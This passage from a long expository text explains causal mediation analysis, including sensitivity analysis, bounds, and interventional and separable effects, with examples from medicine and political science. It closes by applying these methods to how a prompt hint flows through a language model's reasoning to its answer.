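|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of free speech | 5.49 | 5.25 | −0.231 (0.239) |
| Importance of public order | 4.75 | 5.43 | 0.674 (0.303) |
| Tolerance for the Klan | 3.13 | 2.59 | −0.540 (0.340) |

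The mediator is the importance of public order. Under sequential ignorability and without interaction, the indirect effect on tolerance is −0.510 (95% confidence interval −0.969 to −0.051). This is nearly all of the total effect of −0.540, leaving a direct effect of only −0.03. The interval for the total effect runs from −1.206 to 0.126, which includes zero, so the evidence for the indirect effect looks stronger than the evidence for the total effect. With interaction allowed, the indirect effect is −0.566 under the free-speech frame and −0.451 under the public-order frame, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.238).

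The experimenters randomised the newscasts but only observed the attitudes. Imai and colleagues worry in particular about political ideology. Conservatives tend to care more about public order and are, in some instances, more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. Two students who watch the same newscast may therefore differ in both attitude and tolerance because of views they held before the experiment.

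Another weakness is that the experimenters measured the attitudes after the experiment, with further survey questions. Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, advise researchers to measure the mediator before the outcome and to adjust for baseline values of both. If the outcome is measured first, a student who has just expressed intolerance of the rally might stress public order to justify that answer.

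### How strong would the confounder have to be?

Researchers can't measure a confounder after the fact, but they can use a sensitivity analysis to work out how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. Imai and colleagues base theirs on ρ, the correlation between the error terms of two equations. The error in the mediator equation is everything that affects a student's concern for order other than the newscast. The error in the outcome equation is everything that affects tolerance other than the newscast and this concern. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero, but an unmeasured common cause will generally make it nonzero.

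The data contain no information about ρ. Least-squares regression chooses its coefficients so that the leftover part of the outcome is uncorrelated with the treatment and the mediator, and the estimated errors therefore have a correlation of zero whatever the truth is. But if a researcher assumes a value for ρ, the indirect effect follows:

indirect effect = α · (σ_Y / σ_M) · [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

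Here α is the treatment's effect on the mediator. Among people with the same treatment, the mediator and outcome have standard deviations σ_M and σ_Y and correlation r. An ordinary randomised trial is enough to estimate all four.

In the original homework example, α is 1, the two standard deviations are equal and r is 0.5. The same data then yield very different conclusions depending on ρ:

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
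|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.65 | 0.65 |

The true value of ρ is 0.5, because diligence accounts for half the variance of each error. Running the regression without U amounts to assuming the value of ρ in the second row. Imai and colleagues prove that if ρ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the indirect effect can be any number.

The formula gives an indirect effect of zero exactly when ρ equals r, which a researcher can calculate from the data. For the newscasts, r is −0.68, and the indirect effect is still negative if ρ is above that. Sampling error makes the result somewhat more fragile, since the 95% interval includes zero when ρ is between −0.79 and −0.49.

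Ideology would push ρ the other way. If conservatism increases both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan, ρ is positive and the true indirect effect is even more negative than the estimate. Ideology seemed the most worrying confounder, but it would not undermine the finding. A confounder that affects the two ratings in opposite directions could. For example, a student who feels personally threatened by the Klan may worry more about order and tolerate the rally less.

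Imai and colleagues make ρ easier to judge by translating it into variance explained. The square of ρ equals the share of the mediator's error variance that the confounder explains, multiplied by the share of the outcome's error variance that it explains. A confounder that explains 68% of both, for example, could produce a ρ of −0.68. Neither share can exceed 100%, so by this formula each must be at least 0.68², or about 46%, to reach that value. Imai and colleagues state a more cautious threshold of 27.7%, below which they consider the sign of the effect guaranteed.

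Whether −0.68 is reassuring is a matter of judgement. *Lipidomics profiling and circulating triglyceride concentrations in sub-Saharan African individuals*, a medical study that uses the same method, notes that no threshold separates robust results from sensitive ones, but treats values such as 0.5 as relatively robust. The method covers only confounders that precede the treatment and relies on linear equations.

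Linear models can fit poorly even in standard examples. In the JOBS II trial, researchers randomly assigned unemployed adults in Michigan to a job-search seminar or a booklet of tips, then measured their confidence in finding work (the mediator) and their depression (the outcome). Rene, Linero and Slate (2021), in *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data*, show that both ratings are heavily skewed, with many people at the end of the scale. They propose sensitivity parameters that shift average potential outcomes instead. The trial had recorded education, income, economic hardship and much else beforehand, but Rene and colleagues say there is still no way to check whether these covariates include every common cause of confidence and depression.

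### Bounds that need no linear model

Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, make no assumption about the shape of the relations. They express effects as risk ratios, so that 1 means no effect and the total effect is the direct effect times the indirect effect. Their method needs two numbers:

- R₁ is the largest ratio by which the confounder can change the risk of the outcome among treated people with the same mediator value.
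- R₂ is the strength of the association between treatment and confounder that appears when the researcher holds the mediator fixed. In the homework example, this is the link between the programme and diligence among students with equal homework.

They combine these into a bounding factor:

B = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

The true direct effect is at least the estimate divided by B, and the true indirect effect is at most the estimate times B. If either R₁ or R₂ is 1, B is 1 and there is no bias to correct. R₂ is 1 when the treatment does not affect the mediator. In most settings, R₂ is smaller than both the treatment's association with the mediator and the confounder's association with the mediator.

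Ding and VanderWeele apply this to a study of gene variants on chromosome 15 that increase the risk of lung cancer. The variants might do this by making people smoke more or in some other way. The estimated direct effect was a risk ratio of 1.72, with a 95% interval from 1.34 to 2.21, and the indirect effect through smoking was only 1.03. To explain away the direct effect, R₁ and R₂ would both have to exceed 1.72, and the larger would have to exceed 2.83. To bring the lower end of the interval down to 1, both would have to exceed 1.34, and the larger would have to exceed 2.02. A reader who knows the field can then ask whether any plausible confounder is that strong. The bounds still assume that all the independence conditions, including cross-world independence, hold given the measured and unmeasured covariates together.

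### What published studies report

Reviews of applied research suggest that most studies do not clearly address mediator-outcome confounding. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* examined 50 health studies and found that 72% did not clearly report how they dealt with it. Randomised trials do not seem much better. The same review cites *The conduct and reporting of mediation analysis* (Vo and colleagues, 2019), which examined trials published in 2017 and 2018 and found that 57% reported no adjustment for these confounders.

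*Using Mediation Analysis to Understand How Treatments for Paediatric Pain Work* reviews studies whose data came almost entirely from randomised trials. Of their 53 mediation models, 21 adjusted for such confounders, and none of the studies tested how sensitive its results were to unmeasured ones. *A systematic review of mediation analysis frameworks* covers nine studies of heart and metabolic disease in people with HIV. All nine adjusted for some confounders, but none stated its identification assumptions and only two ran a sensitivity analysis.

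These counts cover only what papers reported, and some authors may have considered confounding without writing about it. The choice of method probably matters too. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* found that the traditional regression approach was still the most common in studies from 2015 to 2019, and nothing in that approach prompts a researcher to look for U. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* found that nine epidemiological studies from that year that used causal mediation methods addressed unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding, four of them with a sensitivity analysis. Even among the studies using causal mediation methods, four reported no identification assumptions.

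### Experiments that also change the mediator

Bullock, Green and Ha argue in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) that analyses are likely to be biased when researchers only observe the mediator. They consider randomising the mediator a step in the right direction, but warn that it solves less than psychologists hope. An intervention aimed at one mediator may change others, as when a text meant to make people anxious also makes them angry. It reveals the mediator's effect only for the people whose mediator it changes. And people may differ in how they respond to both the treatment and the mediator.

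The last problem undermines a popular two-step strategy, in which one experiment shows that the treatment changes the mediator and a second shows that the mediator changes the outcome. Suppose that in half of a population the treatment raises the mediator by 3 points, and each point lowers the outcome by 1. In the other half, the treatment does not change the mediator, but each point would raise the outcome by 3. The average effect is +1.5 in the first experiment and +1 per point in the second, and multiplying them gives an estimated indirect effect of +1.5. The true indirect effect is −3 in one half and zero in the other, or −1.5 on average.

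In *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) calculated what can be learned from a trial that randomises only the treatment, when both the mediator and the outcome are yes-or-no variables. Without further assumptions, the range of possible indirect effects always includes zero, so even the direction of the effect remains unknown. To learn more about the indirect effect, they proposed four designs that also change the mediator.

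| Design | What the researcher does | What it still assumes | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Randomises the treatment in one group, and both treatment and mediator in another | Consistency; no interaction for any individual | The average indirect effect |
| Crossover | Gives each person both treatments in turn, setting the mediator in the second round to its first-round value | Consistency; no carry-over between rounds | The average indirect effect |
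| Parallel encouragement | As in the parallel design, but randomly encourages people towards a mediator value | The encouragement acts only through the mediator; nobody does the opposite of what it encourages | A range of effects for people who respond to it |
| Crossover encouragement | As in the crossover design, but randomly encourages some people to repeat their first-round value | The same as for parallel encouragement, and no carry-over | The average effect for people who respond to it |

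The parallel design estimates the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect found in the second group from the total effect found in the first. This works only if each person's direct effect is the same at every mediator value. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the interactions between treatment and mediator average to zero across people, but the design still gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true one is 1. Researchers can use the second group to check the average interaction, but not whether every person's interaction is zero.

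A neuroscience experiment by Knoch and colleagues, as Imai and colleagues describe it, shows how hard the parallel design's assumptions are to meet. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The treatment would be a fair or unfair offer, and the mediator would be activity in a region at the front of the brain, which magnetic pulses can suppress. Every participant wore the apparatus and none knew whether it was stimulating them, so the manipulation probably had little effect on their choices except through that region. However, the pulses made less difference after fair offers than after unfair ones. This means that the treatment and mediator interact, so the parallel design would give the wrong answer.

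The crossover design allows interaction because it observes the same person under both treatments at the same mediator value. Imai and colleagues suggest using it to study racial discrimination in hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent employers fictitious résumés with typically white or typically Black names, and the gap in callbacks was larger for better-qualified applicants. The controlled direct effect therefore depends on which qualifications the researcher invents. A researcher could instead send out the real résumés of Black applicants, first unchanged and then with white-sounding names. This would show how employers would treat the same applicants, with their actual qualifications, if they thought the applicants were white. Sending the two versions to different, randomly matched employers would avoid carry-over.

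Many mediators are harder to set than a line on a résumé. Brader and colleagues found that a negative news story with a picture of a Latino immigrant increased anxiety and opposition to immigration, but no experimenter can assign a level of anxiety. Researchers could try to raise it by asking some participants to write about a time they felt afraid, but even this mild encouragement could go wrong. Participants might guess that the study is about the dangers of immigration, which would affect their answers directly, or writing about a fear might relieve it. Cinelli and colleagues (2025) still list designing experiments for mediation among the open challenges in causal inference. One approach they find promising is to randomise people to a programme for quitting smoking, measure their motivation, and then randomise them again to receive extra motivational support.

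All four designs need some form of consistency, and Imai and colleagues write that the importance of this assumption "cannot be overstated". If it fails in the parallel design, the second experiment still measures the effect of manipulating the mediator but provides no information about how the treatment works. A stronger intervention controls the mediator better, but people are more likely to notice it and react to it.

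## What can be estimated when the assumptions behind natural effects fail?

Researchers may be unable to compute natural effects even if they randomise the treatment and measure every common cause of the mediator and the outcome. The treatment may change one of those common causes, or something hidden may affect the mediator under one treatment and the outcome under the other. In either case, cross-world independence fails. Researchers can then calculate a range for the natural effects or estimate a different kind of effect that needs weaker assumptions.

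### A common cause that the treatment changes

In the example of the drug and the aspirin, the headache affected recovery only by making patients take aspirin. If it also affected recovery directly, the drug would have caused a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) give such an example in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, for which patients take antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. A researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. The mediator M is antibiotic use, the outcome Y is survival, and pneumonia is a treatment-induced confounder, L.

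Adding L to the structural equations gives

L = f_L(A, ε_L)

M = f_M(A, L, ε_M)

Y = f_Y(A, L, M, ε_Y)

The error terms are independent, as in Pearl's model. The potential outcomes are then

M(a′) = f_M(a′, L(a′), ε_M), where L(a′) = f_L(a′, ε_L)

Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, L(a), m, ε_Y), where L(a) = f_L(a, ε_L)

A patient's antibiotic use without AZT and how that patient would do with AZT both depend on ε_L, which here stands for everything other than AZT that makes a patient prone to pneumonia. The first therefore carries information about the second.

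Researchers can deal with an ordinary confounder by measuring it and adjusting for it, but measuring L is not enough. The average they need is

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ E[Y | a, l, m] · P(m | a′, l′) · P(L(a) = l, L(a′) = l′)

where the sum runs over all values of l, l′ and m. Data can supply the first two factors. The third is the share of patients who would have l under one treatment and l′ under the other, and each patient reveals only one of these values. Avin and colleagues call L a "recanting witness", because the calculation uses one value of L for its effect on the outcome and another for its effect on the mediator. They proved that even the results of every possible experiment on these variables would not identify such an effect.

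An invented example based on their proof shows why. In each of two populations, a third of patients would get pneumonia without AZT, and two thirds would get it with AZT. Patients take antibiotics if and only if they have pneumonia. Those who have pneumonia and don't take antibiotics die, and everyone else survives. Each population has three groups of equal size.

| | Group 1 gets pneumonia | Group 2 gets pneumonia | Group 3 gets pneumonia | Survival with AZT and the antibiotics patients would have taken without it |
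|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | Only without AZT | Only with AZT | Only with AZT | 1/3 |
| Second population | With or without AZT | Only with AZT | Never | 2/3 |

With the usual antibiotics, everyone survives whether or not they take AZT. The natural direct effect of AZT on survival is therefore −2/3 in the first population and −1/3 in the second. No experiment could distinguish the two populations. Even if researchers assigned the antibiotics at random, they would find the same rates of pneumonia and survival in both.

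Knowing more about how L responds to the treatment can solve the problem. If doctors were sure that AZT never prevents pneumonia, they could rule out the first population. Andrews and Didelez describe two broader assumptions, either of which lets a researcher work out L(a) from L(a′). In a linear model, the treatment shifts L by the same amount for everyone. Under rank preservation, the size of the shift can vary, but the treatment never changes the order of people's L values. Andrews and Didelez knew of no study that had used rank preservation in practice.

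A researcher can also ask about fewer of the routes from treatment to outcome. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss the JOBS II trial with re-employment as the mediator. The job-search seminar may increase participants' self-efficacy, or confidence in their own abilities, which may help them find work and also improve their mental health directly. Self-efficacy is then L, and the full indirect effect through re-employment is not identifiable. But in the structural model, researchers can identify the part that does not run through self-efficacy. They compare ordinary outcomes without the seminar with

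Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0)))

This is the outcome if the seminar affected only people's chances of finding work and left self-efficacy as it would have been without the seminar. The expression contains L(0) but not L(1), so their joint distribution no longer matters.

### A gene that acts on different variables in different conditions

Cross-world independence can fail even without a treatment-induced confounder. Andrews and Didelez imagine a study of knee replacement surgery in people over 50. The treatment is surgery, the mediator is whether a person walks at a normal speed (above 0.8 metres per second), and the outcome is quality of life. Some people carry a gene variant that damages the knee and makes surgical wounds heal badly.

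Without surgery, carriers of the variant tend to walk more slowly. Surgery removes this effect, because the variant cannot damage an artificial joint, but carriers have more scarring afterwards, which lowers their quality of life. Within either group, the variant does not confound the effect of walking speed on quality of life, because it directly affects only one of them. But M(0) and Y(1, m) both depend on the variant, so they are not independent.

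The mediation formula does not account for this dependence. It overestimates how well people do after surgery if they would walk slowly without it, and underestimates how well the others do. These errors cancel if scarring harms slow and normal walkers equally, but not if the harm depends on walking speed.

Andrews and Didelez tried 327,680 combinations of parameter values for this example. With a yes-or-no outcome, the formula's error never exceeded 0.04, although that could be almost 70% of the effect. With a continuous outcome, the error reached about three standard deviations of the outcome's random variation. It was largest when the variant strongly changed how surgery and walking speed combined to affect the outcome.

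The variant is hypothetical, but earlier studies have found genetic influences on both walking speed and scarring. A researcher would need detailed biological knowledge to suspect such a variable, because there is no sign of it in either the treated or the untreated group. The example also depends on scars not slowing people down. If they did, scarring would be a treatment-induced confounder.

### The range that data allow

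When only cross-world independence is in doubt, researchers can still calculate limits on natural effects. Robins and Richardson gave limits for the natural direct effect when treatment, mediator and outcome are all yes-or-no variables:

Lower limit = max(0, P(M = 0 | A = 0) + E[Y | 1, 0] − 1) + max(0, P(M = 1 | A = 0) + E[Y | 1, 1] − 1) − E[Y | A = 0]

Upper limit = min(P(M = 0 | A = 0), E[Y | 1, 0]) + min(P(M = 1 | A = 0), E[Y | 1, 1]) − E[Y | A = 0]

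Here E[Y | 1, 0] is the average outcome among treated people with M = 0.

In an invented example based on the knee study, 30% of people walk at a normal speed without surgery and 30% report a good quality of life. After surgery, 40% of slow walkers and 80% of normal-speed walkers report a good quality of life. The mediation formula gives a direct effect of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.22.

The limits on the direct effect depend on how many people would have a good quality of life if they had surgery but walked at the speed they would have had without it. These people fall into two groups. The first group would walk slowly without surgery (70% of everyone would) and would do well after surgery at a slow speed (40% would). At least 10% of people must meet both conditions, and at most 40% can. The second group would walk normally without surgery (30%) and would do well after it at a normal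 speed (80%), so it includes between 10% and 30% of people. Together, the two groups make up between 20% and 70% of people. Subtracting the 30% who would have a good quality of life without surgery gives a direct effect between −0.10 and 0.40.

So the direct effect of surgery could be harmful, or almost twice as large as the formula's estimate. A larger sample would not narrow this range, because the range does not come from sampling error. The formula gives 0.22 only because it assumes the overlaps are exactly 0.7 × 0.4 and 0.3 × 0.8.

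The same reasoning works with a measured treatment-induced confounder if researchers replace E[Y | 1, m] with Σₗ E[Y | 1, l, m] P(l | 1). In the AZT example, the limits are −2/3 and −1/3, which equal the effects in the two populations.

Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) show in *Bounds for causal mediation effects* that Robins and Richardson's limits follow from general inequalities about how much two groups can overlap. The effect cannot lie outside the limits, but a narrower range may sometimes be correct. They apply the limits to a trial that randomly assigned infants at high risk of peanut allergy to eat or avoid peanuts until the age of five. Among 530 infants who had no reaction to peanut in an initial skin test, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts became allergic, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. The mediator is whether the ratio of two antibodies, a sign of tolerance to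 peanuts, was above average at the end of the trial.

| What the analysis assumes | Direct effect of avoiding peanuts on the risk of allergy |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions behind the mediation formula | 0.066 |
| The same, without cross-world independence | −0.015 to 0.256 |
| Only that treatment was random | −0.322 to 0.413 |

The single estimate suggests that a little over half of the total effect of 0.118 does not pass through the antibodies. Without the assumption of cross-world independence, the range includes zero but is mostly positive. Breum and colleagues recommend reporting all three results. They also think the trial probably had unmeasured confounding, since many environmental and biological factors may affect both antibodies and allergy. If they are right, the trial supports only the widest range, which does not show whether the direct effect is positive or negative.

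### Other questions about the same drug

Researchers who want a single number can change the question. In the AZT example, the answers differ considerably.

| Effect | Question | Change in survival |
|---|---|---|
| Natural direct effect | What would AZT do if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without it? | −2/3 or −1/3 |
| Controlled direct effect without antibiotics | What would AZT do if nobody took antibiotics? | −1/3 |
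| Controlled direct effect with antibiotics | What would AZT do if everyone took antibiotics? | 0 |
| Interventional direct effect | What would AZT do if a random third of patients took antibiotics, the same share as without AZT? | −2/9 |
| Separable direct effect | What would AZT do if chemists removed whatever in it causes pneumonia? | 0 |

Only the natural direct effect differs between the two populations. Experiments that also assign antibiotics would be enough to find the controlled and interventional effects, and a trial of the modified drug would give the separable effect.

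**Controlled direct effects** suit decisions that would set the mediator to the same value for everyone. They can be estimated despite a measured treatment-induced confounder L, since E[Y(a, m)] = Σₗ E[Y | a, l, m] P(l | a) when L accounts for the confounding. However, they don't measure mediation. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the "portion eliminated", the part of the total effect that would disappear if everyone had mediator value m. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, explains why this is not an indirect effect. Suppose a treatment works only in people with a certain enzyme, half of people have the enzyme, and the treatment never changes who has it. The total effect is 0.5 and the controlled direct effect without the enzyme is 0, so the portion eliminated is 0.5, even though none of the effect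 passes through the enzyme.

**Interventional effects** replace each person's own M(a′) with G(a′), a random draw from the distribution of M(a′) among people with the same covariates. The direct and indirect effects are

E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

Because the draw is random, G(a′) is independent of Y(a, m) by design. This makes cross-world independence unnecessary, so researchers can identify the effects even with a treatment-induced confounder, as long as they have measured it. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2006) describes an early version that uses no potential outcomes, and compares it to standardising death rates, which means comparing two places as if both had the same mix of ages.

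However, a random draw breaks the link between people's mediator values and their needs. In the AZT example, giving antibiotics to a random third of patients leaves some people with untreated pneumonia even if nobody takes AZT. This is why the interventional direct effect is −2/9, a value the natural direct effect cannot take. The broken link also means interventional effects need not add up to the ordinary total effect. Their sum compares two conditions in which the mediator is random, and few doctors would assign treatment that way, as Nabi and Benkeser (2026) point out in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*.

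Miles raises the more basic objection that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even if no individual's effect passes through the mediator. Suppose that in half of a population the treatment switches the mediator on, but the mediator has no effect on the outcome. In the other half, the mediator determines the outcome, but the treatment does not change the mediator. The treatment then raises the share of people with the mediator by 1/2, and switching the mediator on for everyone would raise the average outcome by 1/2 compared with switching it off. Because the interventional indirect effect is defined by assigning the mediator at random, regardless of which half a person belongs to, it equals the product, 1/4, although the treatment helps nobody through the mediator. The two-experiment strategy described in the previous section goes wrong for the same reason. Miles proved that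 with a treatment-induced confounder the false effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such cases and called them "extremely unusual", because the treatment must affect the mediator only in people for whom the mediator makes no difference. Miles replies that a researcher who wants to rule them out must do so with an explicit assumption. Even under that assumption, the interventional effect can have the wrong sign when the true indirect effects all point in the same direction. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) accepts Miles's criticism and proposes intervening on the information that one variable passes to another instead of on the variables themselves.

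**Separable effects** are the effects of two components of the treatment. One, A_M, affects the outcome only through the mediator, and the other, A_Y, only by other routes. Ordinary patients receive both or neither, but a modified treatment might contain just one. The manufacturer in the aspirin example considered making such a treatment by removing whatever causes the headache. If it succeeded, a trial with four groups (both components, neither, or either one alone) could test the assumptions directly. Showing a language model the hint only while it reasons, or only while it answers, divides the hint in the same way.

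If the components act as described and there is no unmeasured confounding, the mediation formula gives the separable effects, which add up to the total effect. If there is a treatment-induced confounder L, the researcher must also decide which component changes it. Breum and colleagues distinguish cases in which A_M, A_Y, or a third component changes L. In each case L takes a single value in each patient, so the joint distribution of L(0) and L(1) is not needed. However, the approach requires a believable way to divide the treatment into components. Nabi and Benkeser think this may be reasonable for vaccines, where some constituents produce immunity and others cause side effects, but more contentious for many other treatments.

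### Finding M(0) before the treatment

Nabi and Benkeser ask what it would take to keep the natural effects themselves but express them without combining two worlds. Their answer is a "susceptibility marker", S, a characteristic that people have before the treatment and that the treatment does not change. For a yes-or-no mediator, they assume that

- without the marker, a person never has the mediator, whether treated or not
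- with the marker, an untreated person always has it.

Together, these assumptions imply that S = M(0). The mixed average then becomes

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₛ E[Y(1, s) | S = s] P(S = s)

Every term on the right refers to a single treatment condition. Before anyone receives the treatment, the marker shows what each person's mediator would be without it, so there is no need to observe the same person under both conditions.

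One example is a vaccine that may cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that infection can also cause. The mediator is infection, and S would equal 1 for people whose exposure and susceptibility are enough to cause infection without the vaccine. The assumptions require that everyone with S = 1 becomes infected if unvaccinated, and that the vaccine never causes an infection. In another example, the treatment is a programme to chlorinate drinking water, and S is a source of faecal contamination upstream of a household's tap.

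If researchers could measure S, they could check parts of these assumptions against data. But a real marker would have to predict the mediator perfectly, and Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that their assumptions are plausible in most settings. Their result mainly shows what researchers would have to know about people beforehand to give a natural effect a single-world meaning.

### Should anyone estimate natural effects?

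Critics object to natural effects even where the bounds are narrow. They argue that a quantity no experiment can check should not guide policy. They also invoke the principle of "no causation without manipulation", because no well-defined intervention gives each treated person the mediator value they would have had without treatment. A health authority can supply antibiotics to everyone or pay for a modified drug, and could use controlled or separable effects to predict the results, but it cannot carry out the policy that a natural direct effect describes.

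Didelez and colleagues take the less absolute position that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning if researchers can say how they would carry out the intervention behind it. In a placebo trial, for example, patients in both groups receive identical-looking tablets. The psychological effect of believing that one is being treated then arises in the same way in both groups, without anyone having to set it to a chosen level, and the remaining difference between the groups is the direct effect of the drug.

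Andrews and Didelez accept the critics' points but still consider the study of causal pathways useful for public health. When cross-world independence is doubtful, they suggest reporting bounds or estimating another effect. Natural effects also do better on Miles's criteria when the question is about mechanism. A natural indirect effect is zero if no individual's effect passes through the mediator, and if all the individual indirect effects have the same sign, it has that sign too. Interventional effects meet these criteria only under further assumptions, and Miles shows that most of the assumptions he considers would also identify the natural effects. A researcher who switches to interventional effects only to avoid untestable assumptions may therefore still need such assumptions to draw a conclusion about mechanism.

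Part of this disagreement is about what the researcher wants to know. An effect tied to a feasible intervention is more useful for choosing among interventions, but it may not explain how the existing treatment works. Avoiding cross-world assumptions also doesn't always yield a more informative answer. Assuming only randomisation in the peanut trial, Breum and colleagues found the same range for the separable and natural direct effects, −0.322 to 0.413. They advise researchers who face unmeasured confounding to choose between the two based on which interests them and which is easier to understand.

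## Is the link between reasoning and answer confounded in a language model?

Diligence, political ideology and the gene variant were a problem in the earlier examples because nobody had measured them. A researcher can list everything that goes into a language model's reasoning and answer, and so check whether the two have a common cause instead of assuming they don't.

### Text generation as equations

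Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, divide each step of text generation into two parts. A neural network computes the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and a sampler uses random noise to pick one. Let A be the hint, C everything else in the prompt, and Tᵢ the token at position i. In this notation, their equations are

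Dᵢ = f_D(A, C, T₁, …, Tᵢ₋₁)

Tᵢ = f_T(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

Dᵢ is the list of probabilities and Uᵢ is the noise. The network's architecture and weights determine f_D, which involves no chance. The noise values are independent of one another and of the prompt.

Collecting all the tokens up to the end of the reasoning gives M, and the tokens after that give the answer:

M = f_M(A, C, U_M)

Y = f_Y(A, C, M, U_Y)

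U_M is the sampling noise for the reasoning, and U_Y is the sampling noise for the answer. A and C appear in the second equation because the prompt is still in the model's input when it writes the answer.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, writes similar equations with whole reasoning steps in place of tokens, and takes the query and the model's parameters as given. The equation for the answer has no noise term. Omitting it is correct if the model always gives its most probable answer, but not if it samples the answer.

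### Why the independence conditions hold

Suppose the researcher fixes C at one value c, for example one question with one set of instructions. The potential outcomes are then

M(a′) = f_M(a′, c, U_M)

Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, c, m, U_Y)

When a, a′, c and m are fixed, M(a′) can vary only with U_M, and Y(a, m) only with U_Y. Since U_M and U_Y are independent, so are M(a′) and Y(a, m). This is cross-world independence if a and a′ differ, and it means there is no mediator-outcome confounding if they are the same.

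The researcher decides whether to include the hint without knowing what the noise will be. A is therefore independent of both noise terms, and so of M(a′) and Y(a, m) together, which is the remaining part of sequential ignorability.

If the sampler always takes the most probable token, there is no noise. With a fixed prompt, both potential outcomes are then constants, so they are independent of every variable.

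These equations are an instance of Pearl's structural model with independent errors, which Andrews and Didelez want researchers to justify before relying on it. Nobody running a medical study can be sure that the error terms for aspirin intake and recovery are independent, but a language model's error terms are the output of a random-number generator that the person running the model can inspect.

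The argument holds only if the mediator is the whole reasoning text. If the mediator were a single step, earlier steps could affect both that step and the answer. This problem is related to what *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) calls sequential confounding.

### Hidden activations

A model's activations are the numbers its network computes between input and output. When the prompt contains a hint, the activations at the hint influence both the reasoning and the answer. They therefore look like a treatment-induced confounder, L, such as the pneumonia in the AZT example.

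Pneumonia was a problem because its equation had an error term, ε_L, and no one could observe both L(0) and L(1) for the same patient. The equation for the activations at the prompt, L = f_L(A, C), has no error term, so L(0) and L(1) each have one value for a given question, and a researcher with access to the model can compute both. In the formula for E[Y(a, M(a′))] with a treatment-induced confounder, the unknown factor was P(L(a) = l, L(a′) = l′). Here that factor equals 1 for one pair of values and 0 for all others, so the formula reduces to the ordinary mediation formula.

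The prompt and the reasoning written so far fully determine the activations at later positions. If the same text follows a different prompt, the network computes new activations for it. A hint in the prompt can therefore change how the network processes the text without changing its wording. Any effect this has on the answer is part of the hint's direct effect.

### Biases from training

Some researchers see a hidden confounder in language models. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the biases a model learns from its training data as an unobserved variable that affects both the query and the answer. It tries to remove this influence with front-door adjustment, Pearl's method for estimating a total effect when cause and outcome have a hidden common cause but a mediator can be observed. The mediator here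 is a shortened form of reasoning. *Causal Prompting* (2024) had already used the method with ordinary reasoning, but it ignored any confounder of the reasoning itself to keep the causal graph simple.

In a study of one model, training does not confound the link between reasoning and answer, even though it shapes both. The weights are the same in every run, and a constant cannot make two other things vary together. Any biases the model learned in training are part of the functions f_M and f_Y. They can make its answers wrong without making the estimated effect of its reasoning wrong. Weights become a confounder when a researcher pools several models, since a more capable model may both reason and answer better.

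Front-door adjustment also requires the query to affect the answer only through the reasoning, so it does not allow for direct effects such as those Zaman and Srivastava found.

The adjustment also changes nothing when the query is fixed, as Li and colleagues take it to be. Their formula for tasks without external knowledge then becomes

Σᵣ P(r | q) · P(answer | r, q) = P(answer | q)

where r is the reasoning and q the query. The right-hand side is simply how often the model gives that answer to that query. Their method does improve accuracy over other ways of prompting, but it also changes the prompt. It samples several reasoning texts, looks up worked examples that resemble them, and queries the model again with those examples included. The better examples could explain the improvement even if there was no confounder to remove.

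### The same question with and without the hint

Chatzi and colleagues describe current language models as "stateless", meaning that they keep no memory or internal state between runs. A researcher can therefore run a crossover trial without carry-over, which is rarely possible with people. The researcher saves the reasoning from the plain question and inserts it into a new run with the hint in the prompt.

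Even this procedure does not show what would have happened in one particular run if the prompt had been different, because each run uses new noise. Chatzi and colleagues make such comparisons possible by reusing the noise. Their sampler adds a noise value to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest sum:

Tᵢ = argmaxₜ (log Dᵢ,ₜ + Uᵢ,ₜ)

In an example based on theirs, the model chooses between two tokens, and the first has a probability of 60% under one prompt and 70% under another. With this sampler and the same noise, every run that picks the first token under the first prompt also picks it under the second. The choice changes in only 10% of runs, always from the second token to the first. A sampler that used unrelated noise for the two sets of probabilities would pick each token as often as this one does under each prompt, but the choice would change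 in 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% of runs.

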